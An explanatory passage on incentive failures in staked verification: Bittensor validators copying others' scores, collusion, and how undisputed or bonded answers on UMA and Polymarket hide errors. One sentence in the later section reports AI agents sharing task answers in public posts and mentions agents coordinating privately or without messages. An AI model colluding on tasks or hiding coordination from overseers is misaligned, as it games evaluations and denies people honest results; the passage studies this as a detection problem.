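Validators can also copy other validators' scores instead of testing miners themselves. Suppose testing miners costs a validator $500 a day and accurate scores earn it $600. A validator with the same stake that copies the published scores also earns about $600, and keeps nearly all of it. Bittensor's documentation calls this weight copying and treats it as a threat to the network, because miners' rewards then depend on fewer independent checks than there are validators.

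Copying is different from collusion, since the copied validator hasn't agreed to it and may lose income because of it. But it makes collusion easier. If two large validators agree to favour a miner, copiers will add their own stake to the false scores without knowing about the agreement.

Bittensor counters copying by hiding new scores for a while, which leaves copiers with only old ones. This helps in a subnet where the best miners change often, but if the ranking stays the same for weeks, old scores remain accurate and copying is still profitable. A heavier penalty for disagreeing with the majority would make the problem worse, because copying is the safest way to agree.

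### Missing cases and missing comparisons

Researchers reported in September 2026 that AI agents outside the laboratory had also shared answers to tasks, in some 18,000 public posts. Agents that coordinate through private messages, or without messages, are much harder to find.

The UMA cases that journalists examine are ones that somebody disputed. About 99% of the proposals in Nechepurenko's records went undisputed. Most were probably correct, but a false answer that nobody challenged would leave the same record as a true one. Losing bettors have a strong reason to investigate large markets but hardly any to investigate small ones. Researchers could estimate the number of missed errors by checking a random sample of undisputed answers against independent sources. Even then, they couldn't tell from a wrong answer whether its proposer was dishonest or careless.

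The record also doesn't show what would happen without stakes, because every proposer in UMA's standard process posts a bond. Kalshi, whose staff settle disputes, is a poor comparison because it has different rules, customers and questions. If false answers are rare on UMA, the bonds may have deterred them, or most proposers may never have wanted to cheat.

Polymarket could learn more about how bond size affects false answers by varying the bond at random, for instance by requiring $750 on some new markets and $5,000 on others of similar size. It would have to check the answers independently, since counting disputes would be misleading. A larger bond might discourage false proposals, but UMA requires a disputer to match it, so fewer people could afford to challenge false answers and some could go undisputed.
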